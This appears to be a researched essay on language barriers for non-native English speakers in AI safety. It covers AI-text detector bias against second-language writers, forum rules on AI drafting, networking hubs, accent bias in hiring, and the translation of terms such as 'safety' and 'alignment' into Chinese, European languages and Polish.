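The commenters disagreed about what a label should tell them. Dawn Drescher cared only whether the ideas were good, and pointed out that busy senior researchers already talk through their ideas with junior colleagues who write the article. Nick Laing wanted to know that he was talking to a person without an AI in between, and said he probably wouldn't read a post if a model had written half the words. He was sad that most capable African writers he saw on LinkedIn now relied on AI. David T understood why non-native speakers wanted more idiomatic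 English, but preferred their own thoughts with a few errors to a mixture of their thoughts and a model's.

Owen Cotton-Barratt worried that a notice at the top would suggest something was wrong with the post, and might push authors toward a worse way of writing to avoid it. Tremlett confirmed that slightly discouraging AI drafting had been part of his reasoning. The labels that replaced the notices still carry some of this stigma, which does the most harm to people who need the help most. A label also can't show why the author used a model. A Brazilian who had a model redraft three pages of careful notes could get the same label as someone who gave it a one-sentence prompt.

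### How detectors mistake people for machines

Many early detectors relied on perplexity, a measure of how predictable a text is, based on the probability a language model gives each word after the words before it. More predictable text has lower perplexity. Models tend to produce predictable text, so these detectors treated low perplexity as a sign of AI. But people writing in a second language often use common words and simple sentences, which are predictable too.

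*GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang et al., 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 TOEFL essays from a Chinese education forum and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays and about 5% of the American ones as AI-generated. All seven flagged 18 of the TOEFL essays, and at least one flagged 89 of the 91.

The researchers then asked ChatGPT to make the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more native, and the false-positive rate fell to about 12%. When they had it simplify the American essays as if a non-native speaker had written them, the rate rose to about 57%. Word choice caused much of the error, since the essays otherwise stayed the same. This also gave non-native writers an incentive to use AI to avoid having their work flagged as AI-written.

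Both samples were small, and the tools are now more than three years old.

### Tests from 2026

The bias has shrunk but persists in some tools. *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) tested Plagramme, a commercial detector, on the same 91 TOEFL essays. Plagramme wrongly flagged 23.1% of them, while the best detector in 2023 had flagged 48%. In Czech, it showed no significant difference between native and non-native writers. Predictable wording no longer seems to explain the errors, since Plagramme's results had almost no correlation with how predictable the text was.

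Free AI detectors vary widely in how often they flag human writing. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, tested 13 of them on documents by non-native English writers, taken from Wordvice, an editing service where one of the researchers works. The detectors flagged between none (Binoculars) and all (Log-rank) of the documents from 2018 to 2022, which almost certainly contain no AI text. The researchers used the same cutoff for every detector, and some of the worst results might improve with a better one.

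After a native-speaking editor corrected each document, the false-positive rate of one detector, Fast-DetectGPT, rose from 25.2% to 31.6%, while that of another, MAGE, fell from 16.7% to 7.6%. So paying a professional editor doesn't reliably protect a writer from being suspected of using AI.

Pangram, which the EA Forum uses for its labels, makes far fewer mistakes of this kind. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports that Pangram's latest version flagged only two of 20,100 web pages from a control period. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), Pangram flagged none of the original research abstracts from 2013 to 2015.

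However, Pangram flagged 64% of those abstracts after a language model had lightly edited them, and 80% of the lightly edited abstracts from 2023 to 2025. GPTZero, a rival tool, flagged 38% and 49%, respectively. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that both tools were rarely wrong when they labeled an essay AI-written, but that Pangram made many more false accusations when essays it labeled "mixed" were also counted.

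These results come from web pages, abstracts and admissions essays, so they may not hold for forum posts by second-language writers. They do suggest that a good detector is now fairly unlikely to flag someone who writes imperfect English without AI help, but may well flag someone who asks a model to polish a draft. The EA Forum's lenient boundaries should spare some of these writers.

The risk is greater on LessWrong, where a high score can mean rejection. The site's rule permits light editing, but Pangram can't determine how a text was written, and one moderator used its score to help decide whether a text needs a block. Nanda's posts scored zero despite substantial AI help, perhaps because he dictates a full draft and edits the result. A less confident writer who accepts every change may score much higher.

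### What each option costs

The forums have tried bans, disclosure and automatic labels. They could also require authors to publish their original text beside the AI version, which neither forum does. Craig Green suggested something similar on the EA Forum, with non-native speakers in mind. He wanted authors to post their whole exchange with the model so that readers could see how the text developed.

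| Option | Cost to readers | Cost to moderators | Cost to non-native writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | Some good ideas never appear | Finding AI text and handling complaints | More time writing, or the risk of removal |
| Disclosure by the author | Notices that may be missing or false | Checking whether notices are honest | Suspicion, which honest writers bear most |
| Automatic label | A rough signal that can't tell editing from ghostwriting | Handling disputes and relying on an outside tool | A possible label for polishing their own draft |
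| Original beside AI version | A longer page | Judging originals they may not be able to read | Publishing their unpolished text |

A ban makes sense if moderators' time is the scarcest resource, and LessWrong's moderators make a good case that it is. A ban also burdens non-native speakers, who needed much longer than native speakers to write a first draft in the ecology survey. Disclosure seemed fairer, but it depended on writers' honesty, and the EA Forum dropped it within two months. Labels are better for non-native writers than a ban because their posts are at least published.

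Publishing the original answers the argument about testimony better than the other options, since readers get the author's own words and can check what the model did with them. TsviBT writes, "Just give me the prompt." But the original could itself be machine-written. In the web study, the latest version of Pangram caught only 71% of machine-written text in languages other than English, so a moderator couldn't rely on it to tell whether a Vietnamese original was genuine.

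Many non-native speakers in AI safety learned the subject in English, so their original would be a rough English draft anyway. LessWrong's editor already lets an author publish the rough draft as the post and put the polished version underneath in an AI block. Moderators would then judge the author's own writing, and readers could use whichever version they found easier. The rough draft would still have to meet the site's standard for a first post, and it might lose readers who stop at the first ungrammatical sentence.

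## Getting known in Berkeley and London

Forum posts are one way for a newcomer to get noticed. Another is to meet people who already work in AI safety, which is easiest in its two main hubs, the San Francisco Bay Area and London. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently vetted applicants for a new team, explains why it helps to be known. A stranger's application means he has to start checking a random person from the internet, he says, while with "someone I already know, it's just so much easier." (Transformer is a publication about AI whose main funder, Coefficient Giving, also pays for much of the work it covers.)

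Altair's preference makes sense for a small team. A bad hire is expensive, and AI safety is too young to have a standard qualification he could use to judge competence. Someone who has worked or argued with a candidate already has a way to judge it. But the preference disadvantages equally good applicants whom nobody in Berkeley has met.

According to Transformer, the Alignment Forum also requires authors to gain "significant trust" from existing members before they can join, even if they do alignment research for a living. The site's advice is to write a lot of great alignment content and post it on LessWrong. A researcher in Jakarta can do this without travelling, but has to write in English, in a style that LessWrong readers like, and within LessWrong's limits on AI help.

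Fellowships such as MATS accept applications from strangers, which should help people without contacts. But according to Transformer, applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years, and few applicants now get in. No AI safety employer or fellowship appears to publish how many of its successful candidates had a referral, so most of the evidence on whether knowing people helps comes from personal accounts.

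### Shared offices in Berkeley

Much of Berkeley's AI safety work happens in a few shared buildings. *An EA's guide to Berkeley and the Bay Area* lists Constellation, which has a visiting fellows program, and FAR Labs, which takes applications for short visits and long-term memberships. A third, Lighthaven, hosts events and programs, including MATS.

*What's the theory of change of "Come to the bay over the summer!"?* (2022), a post by someone who had recently made the trip, explains that impressive people at an office already trust a visitor somewhat, because the visitor must have passed several filters to get there. The writer also heard about more fellowships, grants and jobs the closer they got to such places. They guessed that talking to people influenced by the Bay Area would bring less than half the benefit of going there.

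A year later the writer said they had been overconfident, and that much of what they gained had depended on their personality and on the offices open to them. They added that visitors who were less outgoing or lacked easy access often got much less from the trip, and that perhaps as many people disliked the Bay Area as liked it. A survey of 53 summer visitors was more favorable, though it left out people who couldn't go. On average, respondents rated their likelihood of recommending a visit at 7.85 out of 10, and only about five thought their own visit had not been worth it.

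One commenter on the 2022 post thought it read like a generic guide to social climbing, and warned that learning Berkeley's manners takes time away from learning the mathematics that alignment needs. Another pointed out that the system disadvantages people who have to support a family or who aren't good at schmoozing. A defender of the system replied that it rewards skills the movement values, and that anyone who knows one well-connected member can reach a hundred more, perhaps in a single weekend.

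That may be true for someone who lives a few hours' drive away, but someone in Hanoi also needs a visa and an expensive flight to come for the weekend. The point about skills is stronger for people who organize groups than for researchers, since someone can be good at mathematics and bad at socializing. The writer of the post, then a community organizer, accepted that networking probably mattered less for technical researchers, though still more than they had expected.

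### Interviews with people in Berkeley

In February 2023, another visitor asked people in Berkeley what they found hard to say or think about there. The visitor formally interviewed fewer than ten people, spoke more casually with around 30, and turned about ten of their experiences into short anonymous stories. Some of the stories seemed typical and others were included because they were surprising, so they can't show how common these experiences are. Each story has a note on whether the interviewee still agreed with it months later.

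"Valentine" happened to talk to an established professional, who invited him to an after-hours party at an office. He hadn't known such parties existed. Several prominent alignment researchers there gave him ideas that might help his own research. He wondered whether he would ever have heard of the party without that conversation.

"Hamlet," a young researcher who had come to find mentors, avoided asking questions that might sound stupid because he feared that people who thought him dumb would ignore him. He later softened this view. The stories don't give anyone's first language, but the same fear would hurt a second-language speaker more, because asking questions is how they find out what they missed. The French co-director of EA Switzerland, whose essay on native speakers came up earlier, writes that non-native speakers often want people to slow down or repeat something but don't ask because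 it can make them look incompetent.

Others loved Berkeley. "Romeo," who had come for an AI safety program, felt in his first week that he had finally come home, to people who took the possibility of the world ending seriously. But such a close community can be hard to get away from. One reader, who had stayed in the Bay Area for up to six weeks at a time, reported that at nearly every social event, more than a quarter of the guests worked in the same office as they did. They had not found this in Boston, Oxford or Washington.

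### London's shared office

London has a similar office, the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), which opened in September 2023. It housed several research organizations and training programs, including Apollo Research, ARENA and BlueDot Impact, as well as independent researchers. Open Philanthropy's *London Initiative for Safe AI* (2025) records a grant of £1,268,000 for LISA's general costs. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, also funds many of the groups that people go there to meet.

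Individuals and organizations apply for LISA membership, and resident researchers can host visitors. The founders expected many applications from people living in the United States or Europe who wanted a short-term base in London. A written application is fairer to strangers than a chance invitation, but an outsider who wants to come as a guest still needs to know a resident.

LISA also holds events for people who have no contacts yet. At a mixer advertised as *How can I make AI go well?*, the hosts gave priority to professionals who did not yet work in AI safety. They asked guests about their interests and matched them with people for speed networking. This gave guests the kind of introduction that Valentine got by luck, though they still had to be in London. Nobody appears to have interviewed people at LISA about its social life, so it is hard to know whether newcomers find London easier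 than Berkeley.

### A Russian-language editor's account

Aleksei Khvostov spent fifteen years as an editor in Russian-language media before trying to move into AI safety. In a 2026 essay on the EA Forum, he argues that mid-career people from outside the English-speaking world face different constraints from the students most programs are designed for. He published the essay a few years after moving to the United States and translated it with help from Claude.

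His main claim is that the barriers combine, so removing one leaves the others in place. The same person may be short of money, contacts and time, hold a foreign degree that employers discount, and not know the field's unwritten rules. A free online course may be enough for a student in London, but a lawyer in Warsaw with two children could finish the same course and still be unable to take an unpaid fellowship or find anyone to read a draft.

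He also thinks that some barriers are much easier to overcome alone than others. Applicants can make up for an unfamiliar degree by publishing something that shows their skill, such as a small, reproducible test of an AI system or a policy memo. He has done this himself. A lack of contacts is the hardest barrier, because getting into a private chat group or learning whom to talk to depends on other people. Livestreaming a conference doesn't solve this, since it shares the talks, which are often available anyway, but not the hallway conversations. Some events offer travel grants, but these are limited and often easier for students to use.

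Other accounts support parts of this. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* argues that the main fellowships suit entry-level applicants and that the field should recruit mid-career people. Someone in Bangalore with a background in business software completed a career bootcamp run by the Centre for Effective Altruism in June 2026. They found it an excellent introduction but struggled to keep up the momentum afterward. They also thought the community's diversity efforts had focused more on race and gender than on geography, class and education.

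Khvostov describes his essay as one person's experience, and it can't separate the effects of being foreign from those of being mid-career. An American nurse with a mortgage would also struggle to take six months of unpaid work. To tell the two apart, someone would have to compare mid-career applicants from inside and outside the English-speaking world, and nobody seems to have done this.

His best proposal is for organizations to offer small, paid, part-time projects. He argues that a paid task with a clear product works as a test, in reply to the obvious objection that money is scarce and newcomers are unproven. It would also address Altair's problem, because an employer can learn from a finished piece of work some of what they would otherwise learn by knowing the person. Someone still has to design the task and review the result, and in a small organization that person's time may be harder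 to find than the money.

### When a different style looks like poor reasoning

Khvostov also describes a barrier that remains after a newcomer learns good English. People in AI safety and effective altruism like writers to state their assumptions, say how confident they are in each claim and produce work that others can check. He thinks these habits are useful, but that people who grew up with them mistake them for rationality itself. In some intellectual traditions, writers show authority by drawing many things together into one account without stopping to list doubts. Readers in AI safety may take this difference in presentation for bad reasoning.

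One Berkeley interviewee, "Adrian," develops ideas through free association, parables and anecdotes. Before posting on LessWrong, he restructures the text and adds citations and explicit arguments, because he fears that rationalists would otherwise dismiss it. A non-native speaker would have to do this in addition to translating their ideas into English. Another interviewee, "Cato," felt that people in these circles tended to tear down half-formed ideas, so he often kept his to himself. He still felt this way months later.

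There is a good case for the style. Clearly stated assumptions let readers judge an argument on its own when they have never heard of the author. Newcomers might do worse in a field where people gained authority by sounding confident. The rules are also fairly easy to learn once someone explains them. Khvostov's own essay follows them closely, with a clearly marked central claim, a note on its limits and a request for correction.

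He objects that people rarely explain the rules, and he wants programs to teach them openly. This would take few resources and would also help native speakers from other professions, such as civil servants and nurses, who have to learn the same conventions.

### A French organizer's account

The co-director of EA Switzerland makes the more basic complaint that non-native speakers sound less convincing. They lose some of their meaning when they put a thought into English, and listeners can mistake this for incompetence. The co-director presented an early version of the argument on a panel at a 2023 EA conference in Boston, and was scared to do so because the audience was mostly native speakers. Afterward, many non-native speakers related to it and many native speakers acknowledged the problem.

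The essay describes a vicious circle in which native English speakers hold most of the influential positions and tend to fund projects they find easy to understand, often from people like themselves. The co-director suggests having several teams of grantmakers with different strategies, rather than asking funders to back projects they don't believe in.

The most critical reply came from the commenter who compared English in EA jobs to height in basketball. The commenter thought native speakers should try to understand what their colleagues are dealing with, and non-native speakers should work on their English, as most already do. The commenter saw no need to change the movement's structure. The co-director agreed that personal effort was necessary but thought a different structure could also help.

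The reader who compared EA with academia and startups offered no figures. If those fields need English as much as EA does and are still more linguistically mixed, job requirements can't explain why EA has so many native speakers. A third reader thought that leaders needed logic, statistics and knowledge of a science more than polished English, as long as they wrote clearly enough in their own language for someone to translate.

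Readers also disagreed about whether technology would solve the problem. One expected ChatGPT to make writing skill less valuable. Another replied that ChatGPT couldn't help in interviews or one-to-one meetings at conferences, where people form much of their impression of someone.

Both accounts come from people who got far enough to publish an essay that the community read, and one of them runs a national organization. People who gave up after their first conference may have had a worse time, or may have left for reasons unrelated to language.

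### Do listeners believe a foreign accent less?

Psychologists have tested part of the French co-director's claim. In *Why don't we believe non-native speakers?*, Lev-Ari and Keysar (2010) had 28 Americans listen to 45 trivia statements, such as "A giraffe can go without water longer than a camel can." The speakers were either native or had a mild or heavy foreign accent. Listeners marked how true each statement seemed on a 14-centimeter line. They knew that the speakers were only reading what the experimenter had written, so the speakers' own knowledge should not have mattered.

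Listeners placed native speakers' statements an average of 7.59 centimeters from the "definitely false" end of the scale, compared with 6.95 for mild accents and 6.84 for heavy ones. Lev-Ari and Keysar think people mistook the effort of understanding an accent for a sign that the statement was false. In a second experiment, they told 27 new listeners about this possibility in advance. The difference from native speakers disappeared for mild accents but remained for heavy ones.

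The gaps were only about 5% of the line, and later results have been mixed. In 2021, Lev-Ari and a colleague found a similar penalty for Polish accents in Britain, which shrank if listeners had first heard some stories in Polish-accented English. Barlow, Beardsley and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of exposure and explicit stereotypes on veracity judgments*, repeated that study with the same recordings and 216 participants in England. Neither the accent nor hearing the stories first affected how true the statements seemed. The stories didn't improve comprehension this time, so these listeners may already have found the accent easy. In that case, the original explanation could still be right for accents that are harder to follow.

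Lorenzoni, Faccio and Navarrete (2024), in *Does Foreign-Accented Speech Affect Credibility?*, had 60 Italians listen to either native speakers or foreigners from 16 countries. The listeners rated the truth of new statements on a six-point scale, giving native speakers an average of 3.58 and foreigners 3.50, which was not a reliable difference. The paper also lists earlier failures to repeat the 2010 result, including one in Switzerland. But when a separate group rated the voices, foreign speakers scored lower on eight of 11 traits, including competence (4.69 against 5.20 out of seven).

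People seem to believe a fact about equally whether they hear it in a native or a foreign accent, at least when they can follow the speaker, but they may think less of a speaker with a foreign accent. The second effect probably matters more for a newcomer, because someone they meet at a shared office will mostly be deciding whether the newcomer is worth talking to again.

What listeners think of a speaker can also affect how they receive the speaker's ideas. In *The influence of accent on the evaluation of trust-building efforts during conflict*, native Hebrew speakers heard a proposal from a Palestinian delegate whose Hebrew had either a heavy Arabic accent or none. They rated the accented delegate as less competent and less warm, and then judged his proposal less favorable to them. A political conflict is very different from a grant interview, and hostility between the two groups may explain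 much of the result.

### Accents in job interviews

The evidence on hiring is more consistent. *A Meta‐Analysis of Accent Bias in Employee Interviews* (Maindidze, Randall and colleagues, 2025) combined results from 7,596 participants and found that interviewers favored candidates with standard accents by 0.46 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average candidate with a standard accent scores higher than about two-thirds of those without one. These studies cover all non-standard accents, though, which can include regional ones. The University of Queensland (2022) describes an earlier review of 27 papers, in which the bias was strongest against people from marginalized or minority groups.

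Maindidze and colleagues' results also bear on the basketball comparison. The accent penalty was not significantly different in jobs that involve more speaking, where it should be larger if interviewers marked accents down because the work requires clear speech. The penalty also did not depend on how easily interviewers understood the candidate. It was most strongly linked to the stereotype that people with such accents are less competent.

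*Foreign Accents and Employer Beliefs* (Taveras, Tonguc and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that supports the same point. Workers recorded a short text about their taste in drinks and desserts and took tests of mathematics or verbal skill. The researchers used AI to make two versions of each recording in the same artificial voice, one with the worker's accent and one with a neutral American accent. People playing employers heard one version, guessed the worker's score and decided how much to pay for it, with real money at stake.

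Employers who heard the accent expected lower scores in both mathematics and verbal skill, although the mathematics test used almost no English. They offered accented workers 3.5% less for mathematics and 7.9% less for verbal skill. When employers also saw information about a worker's test performance, the pay gap in mathematics disappeared, but the gap in verbal skill remained, at 16%.

This gives some support to Khvostov's advice to show finished work, at least for technical roles. Someone who wants to do interpretability research can send code, which may matter more than their accent. The advice looks less promising for policy and communications, where employers in the experiment kept their doubts even after seeing evidence. But these employers were online participants making small payments, and a real manager would see much more of a candidate's work.

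The commenter who defended the importance of English still has a point. These experiments mostly vary pronunciation, and Taveras and colleagues had every worker read from the same template. In a real interview, a non-native speaker may also choose a less exact word or give a shorter answer. A manager can reasonably count that against someone applying to brief members of Parliament, but doing so is much harder to justify when hiring an engineer.

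Freie Universität Berlin's *New Meta-Analysis Shows That Having a Dialect or Accent May Disadvantage Applicants* reports that professional recruiters were no less biased than other people against candidates with non-standard speech, and that interviewers who spoke a non-standard variety themselves were just as biased. So adding a few non-native speakers to a grantmaking team might not remove this bias, although they could still know which Swiss projects are selective. The researchers recommend structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same prepared questions about the job and interviewers score the content of the answers. An organization can adopt these without waiting for each interviewer to become more understanding.

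### Interpretation at conferences

Conferences combine the problems of accent, style and acquaintance. In *How Do Language Barriers in EA Conferences Hinder Global Collaboration*, a forum user who signs as Andrew writes that many EA conferences and AI safety workshops are held mainly in English, without routine interpretation. He suggests creating an organization to train interpreters in AI safety vocabulary, starting with Spanish and English. He thinks groups in Latin America already produce useful work on AI that doesn't fully reach the wider discussion. He asks whether anyone has measured the loss, but offers no data of his own.

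Interpretation would help most with scheduled talks, because one person speaks at a time and the interpreter can prepare the terms in advance. Speakers may benefit more than listeners, who can often watch a subtitled recording later. In the ecology survey, many early-career researchers avoided giving talks in English. A Colombian researcher who could present in Spanish would become known to people who might otherwise never hear of the work.

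Interpreters would help less in one-to-one meetings, where people make most of their contacts. Few organizers could pay for an interpreter at every table, and interpreting slows down a half-hour conversation. One reader of the French co-director's essay expected earpieces to do the translating within a few years, and another replied that they already existed and were getting pretty good. Earpieces could help two people at a quiet table, but probably not someone trying to join six researchers all talking at once.

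## Translating "safety", "alignment" and "corrigibility"

Many languages don't yet have an agreed word for every technical term that an interpreter at an AI safety conference needs. In Chinese, *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", so the usual term for "AI safety" also means "AI security". The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a Washington think tank, noted that this ambiguity often makes it hard to distinguish between different types of extreme risk.

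English speakers in the field distinguish "safety" from "security". They use "security" for work against attackers who try to steal an AI system or tamper with it. The British government set up an AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025 to emphasize national security and criminal misuse. English readers could tell from the new name that the priorities had changed, but readers of a Chinese newspaper that used *anquan* for both names would see no change.

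Translation from Chinese into English also causes confusion. *AI Safety in China* (2025), a review by the Beijing AI safety group Concordia AI, reports that a major Communist Party meeting in July 2024 called for oversight systems to ensure the "safety" of AI. Official translations of some earlier documents had used "security". An English reader could take this for a change of policy, but the translators may have just chosen a different English word for the same Chinese one. The meeting grouped AI with cybersecurity, biological security and natural disasters, a list that covers both meanings.

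### Zhao's proposal

Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全* (roughly, "this *anquan* is not that *anquan*"), proposes keeping *anquan* for safety and using *anbao* (安保) for security. Zhao, who works at Wuhan University's school of cyber science, addresses the paper to Chinese computer scientists and engineers. The Chinese text comes first, with a complete English version after it for arXiv's moderators and foreign readers. (This order suggests that arXiv's language rule is looser in practice than the blog critic quoted earlier believed.)

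The proposal relies on a distinction that Zhao takes from Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who study the reliability of critical systems. Safety concerns the harm a system might do to its surroundings, and security concerns the harm the surroundings might do to the system. A self-driving car that fails to recognize a pedestrian in fog has a safety problem, even if every part works as designed. If someone breaks into its software remotely, the car has a security problem. Zhao accepts that these definitions are incomplete and that one kind of problem can cause the other. A cyberattack can disable a train's brakes, and an emergency maintenance password, which exists for safety, can let an attacker in.

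Zhao's main example is a review of a self-driving car. The manufacturer argues that it has dealt with every hazard it identified. But an attacker could get around the check on software updates and install an update that changes how the car detects objects. This is a security threat that undermines a safety argument. If the review documents call everything an *anquan* problem, the reviewers may only check whether the list of hazards is complete and not ask how the manufacturer protects its updates.

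Some technical terms become nearly unreadable in translation. "Security-informed safety", which means accounting for possible attacks in a safety argument, comes out as something like "*anquan*-informed *anquan*". According to Zhao, Chinese researchers know the difference between safety and security but have to explain it each time, because they have no stable pair of words for titles, keyword lists or checklists.

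*Anbao* is already an ordinary word for protecting people and property. China and Peru use it in the name of a joint arrangement to protect Chinese staff and companies in Peru. Zhao considered *anfang*, but it suggests burglar alarms and surveillance cameras and would sound odd in a paper on cryptography.

Zhao discusses three objections:

- **The old usage is too established to change.** Zhao considers this the strongest objection, since *anquan* is in the titles of China's cybersecurity and data security laws, as well as in standards, textbooks and the names of academic disciplines. The reply is to leave official names alone and start with new papers, courses and glossaries, which can give the official term and the new one side by side. Zhao also argues that the problem gets worse as the ambiguous word spreads into forms and databases, where nobody is present to explain it.
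- **_Anbao_ doesn't sound like a computing term.** Neither did "firewall", "sandbox" or "cloud" at first. Zhao thinks the word's association with public protection is useful, because security involves more than encryption and software flaws.
- **Safety and security are too closely connected to separate.** Zhao answers that causes, symptoms and treatments are also connected in medicine, and doctors still need a word for each. Engineers can only study how an attack leads to an accident if they can tell the two apart.

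The third reply is convincing. The first depends on whether other authors adopt the word, and Zhao accepts that the word will die out if it doesn't help them. The paper doesn't document any real accident or failed review that the ambiguity caused, so the size of the problem is unknown. The proposal would help engineers most and do less to resolve the dispute over what Chinese AI companies mean when they promise *anquan*.

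### What the companies promised

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI, signed AI safety commitments. China's AI Industry Alliance, a consortium guided by the industry ministry, organized the pledge and released it in Chinese and English. The Chinese text used the word *anquan*, and the English text used "AI safety and security".

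A successor from July 2025 shows how the translators handled the word. Secrss' *中国人工智能安全承诺框架* (2025), a post on a Chinese security news site, prints the full text in both languages.

| Chinese text, with *anquan* left untranslated | Official English |
|---|---|
| *Anquan* teams | "security and safety teams" |
| *Anquan* and reliability of models | "safety and reliability" |
| *Anquan* of training data | "security of training data" |
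| Infrastructure *anquan* | "infrastructure security" |
| Frontier *anquan* research | "frontier safety and security research" |
| *Anquan* governance | "AI safety, security and governance" |

Most of these choices are sensible. "Security" fits protecting data and infrastructure against intruders, and "safety" fits testing whether a model gives reliable medical advice. Where the meaning was unclear, the translators used both words. But the English version carefully distinguishes two ideas, and the Chinese version does not. Elsewhere, the Chinese version describes the commitments as a key to gaining the trust of society, while the English version refers to the trust of "the international community".

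The English and Chinese names of the organization behind the 2025 version differ in a similar way. In English it is the China AI Safety and Development Association, while its Chinese name puts development before safety and uses "research network" instead of "association".

### What the testing standard covers

China's official standard for testing chatbots and other generative AI services gives a much more specific account of *anquan*. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, published an English translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The government issued the standard in April 2025, and it took effect that November. It applies mainly to services that could shape public opinion or mobilize people.

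An appendix lists 31 risks in training data and generated content:

| Group | Number of risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violating core socialist values | 8 | Inciting subversion of state power, harming the national image, undermining national unity, promoting terrorism, pornography |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, beliefs, gender, age, health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, disclosing trade secrets |
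| Violating other people's rights | 7 | Harm to health, defamation, breach of privacy |
| Failing the needs of sensitive services | 2 | Inaccurate or useless answers in medicine or finance |

Political risks come first, although the top group also includes risks Western companies try to prevent, such as the promotion of terrorism. None of the 31 risks is about an AI system escaping human control or helping someone build a biological weapon. The standard is based on a 2024 technical document that did mention deception and self-replication as long-term risks. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* says the final versions of China's first national AI standards still focus on current harms rather than emerging frontier risks.

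The standard also requires a company to test for the risks with a bank of at least 2,000 questions, updated at least once a month, with at least 50 for each political or discrimination risk and at least 20 for each of the others. At least 90% of the sampled answers must be free of all 31 risks. The company also needs at least 500 questions that the model should not refuse, including some about China's political system, beliefs and history, so a model has to give acceptable answers about politics rather than decline to discuss it.

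The standard's Chinese authors translated its title as "basic security requirements". CSET used "safety" in most places because the standard mainly concerns accidents and unforeseen problems rather than deliberate abuse or sabotage. Either word can mislead American readers. "Security" might make them think of hackers and "safety" of runaway AI, but neither word would probably make them think of a chatbot's answers about Taiwan.

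Zhao's proposal wouldn't help here. A chatbot that criticizes the Party and a chatbot that helps someone make a weapon both affect the world around them, so both would still come under *anquan*.

### Do China and the West mean the same thing?

Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, sees the December 2024 pledge as a sign of agreement between Chinese and Western companies. He compares it with the commitments that OpenAI, Anthropic and others signed around the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Both include red-teaming (trying to make a model misbehave), openness about what models can and can't do, and dedicated safety staff, sometimes in identical words. Only one Chinese company, Zhipu AI, had signed the Seoul version. Singer thinks that the Chinese pledge was probably modeled on it, and that China often adopts an international idea by first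 launching a domestic version in the Party's vocabulary.

He also notes that the Seoul commitments call for companies to set limits on dangerous abilities and decide what they will do if a model crosses them. The Chinese pledge covers data and infrastructure more fully and includes a line on open-source models, but focuses less on limits. So the two sets of commitments are more alike in their methods than in their purposes. For example, a company can use red-teaming to look for either bioweapon recipes or forbidden opinions.

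The China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and propaganda, argues that political security has priority in China. The testing standard had been in preparation since early 2024, so the companies would have known about it when they signed the pledge, and ten of the 17 signatories contributed to it. The project concludes that the standard is probably a fair guide to what the pledge meant by safety and security. A set of sample questions, partly created by a body that helped draft the standard, treats the promotion of human rights as a possible threat to state power.

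To see the effect, the project asked three Chinese chatbots in English to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programs. The models from DeepSeek and Zhipu named no programs and described the government's work to preserve ethnic cultures. Alibaba's model recommended some programs but added praise for government initiatives. This small test shows that the political rules affect answers in English, but it can't show whether the same companies also test for catastrophic risks.

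Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, report that some Chinese institutions, members of the association behind the 2025 pledge, test both for answers that harm China's national image and for advice on making dangerous chemicals. The researchers add that the quality of these tests is sometimes unclear.

The strongest evidence for convergence comes from TC260, the committee responsible for the testing standard. In 2024 it also published a broader framework on AI risks, which covered loss of control and the misuse of AI in biology and hacking. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found growing concern about loss of control in the framework's second edition, alongside the Party's continued focus on controlling information. The third edition, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework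 3.0* (2026), is bilingual and uses "safety" in its English title. One of its five principles is to prevent loss of control. Its preface warns that AI is starting to improve itself and that humans might become unable to predict or control the speed and direction of this process.

An AI safety researcher in Berkeley would recognize that worry. But the framework is guidance, while the testing standard supports the process of registering services with the regulator before release. The agreement on catastrophic risks is real, but the tests that companies have to pass are mostly about content. Someone who reads only the framework or only the standard will get a misleading idea of what *anquan* means in China.

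A Chinese student trying to enter the field could search for jobs in AI *anquan* and find content filtering, network defense and alignment research under one heading.

### Safety and security in European languages

Like Chinese, German and Spanish each have one word for both safety and security (*Sicherheit* and *seguridad*). Engineers distinguish the two with longer terms, such as *funktionale Sicherheit* for safety in machinery and *Informationssicherheit* for the protection of information. In Spanish, the International Atomic Energy Agency uses *seguridad tecnológica* for nuclear safety and *seguridad física* for nuclear security. Many German engineers use the English words "safety" and "security".

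French industries use the words *sûreté* and *sécurité* differently. In the nuclear industry, *sûreté* means preventing accidents. In aviation, it means preventing hijackings and sabotage, while *sécurité* means preventing accidents. French AI organizations mostly use *sécurité*, so a pilot and a nuclear engineer could form different first impressions of what these organizations do.

The European Union has to write its laws in all of these languages. In the AI Act, a "safety component" is a *composant de sécurité* in French, a *Sicherheitsbauteil* in German and a *componente de seguridad* in Spanish. "Cybersecurity" is a separate compound in each, so a lawyer can tell the two apart without a new root like *anbao*. But the translation of "AI safety" is still ambiguous in all three languages. A newcomer who hears *KI-Sicherheit* at a German career fair may think of protecting computers from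 hackers, because most jobs in *Sicherheit* at technology companies involve that.

### Several words for "alignment"

The English term "alignment" is a metaphor that doesn't specify what should be lined up with what, so translators have to decide which part of the idea to keep. Polish has at least four candidate translations. Members of the Polish effective altruism community debated the options at length on Slack before settling on *dostosowywanie*. Polish Wikipedia and a Polish government document use two other words, and a language model used a fourth when translating an AI safety essay.

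| Language | Word | Literal meaning | What a newcomer might infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish | *dostosowywanie* (community's choice) | Making something suitable for a purpose | Customizing an AI product for its users |
| Polish | *zgodność* (Wikipedia) | Compliance or consistency | Following laws and regulations |
| Polish | *wychowywanie* (government document) | Bringing up a child | Teaching an AI good character over many years |
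| Polish | *wyrównanie* (language model) | Leveling or evening out | Making AI fair, as in the phrase for "equal opportunity" |
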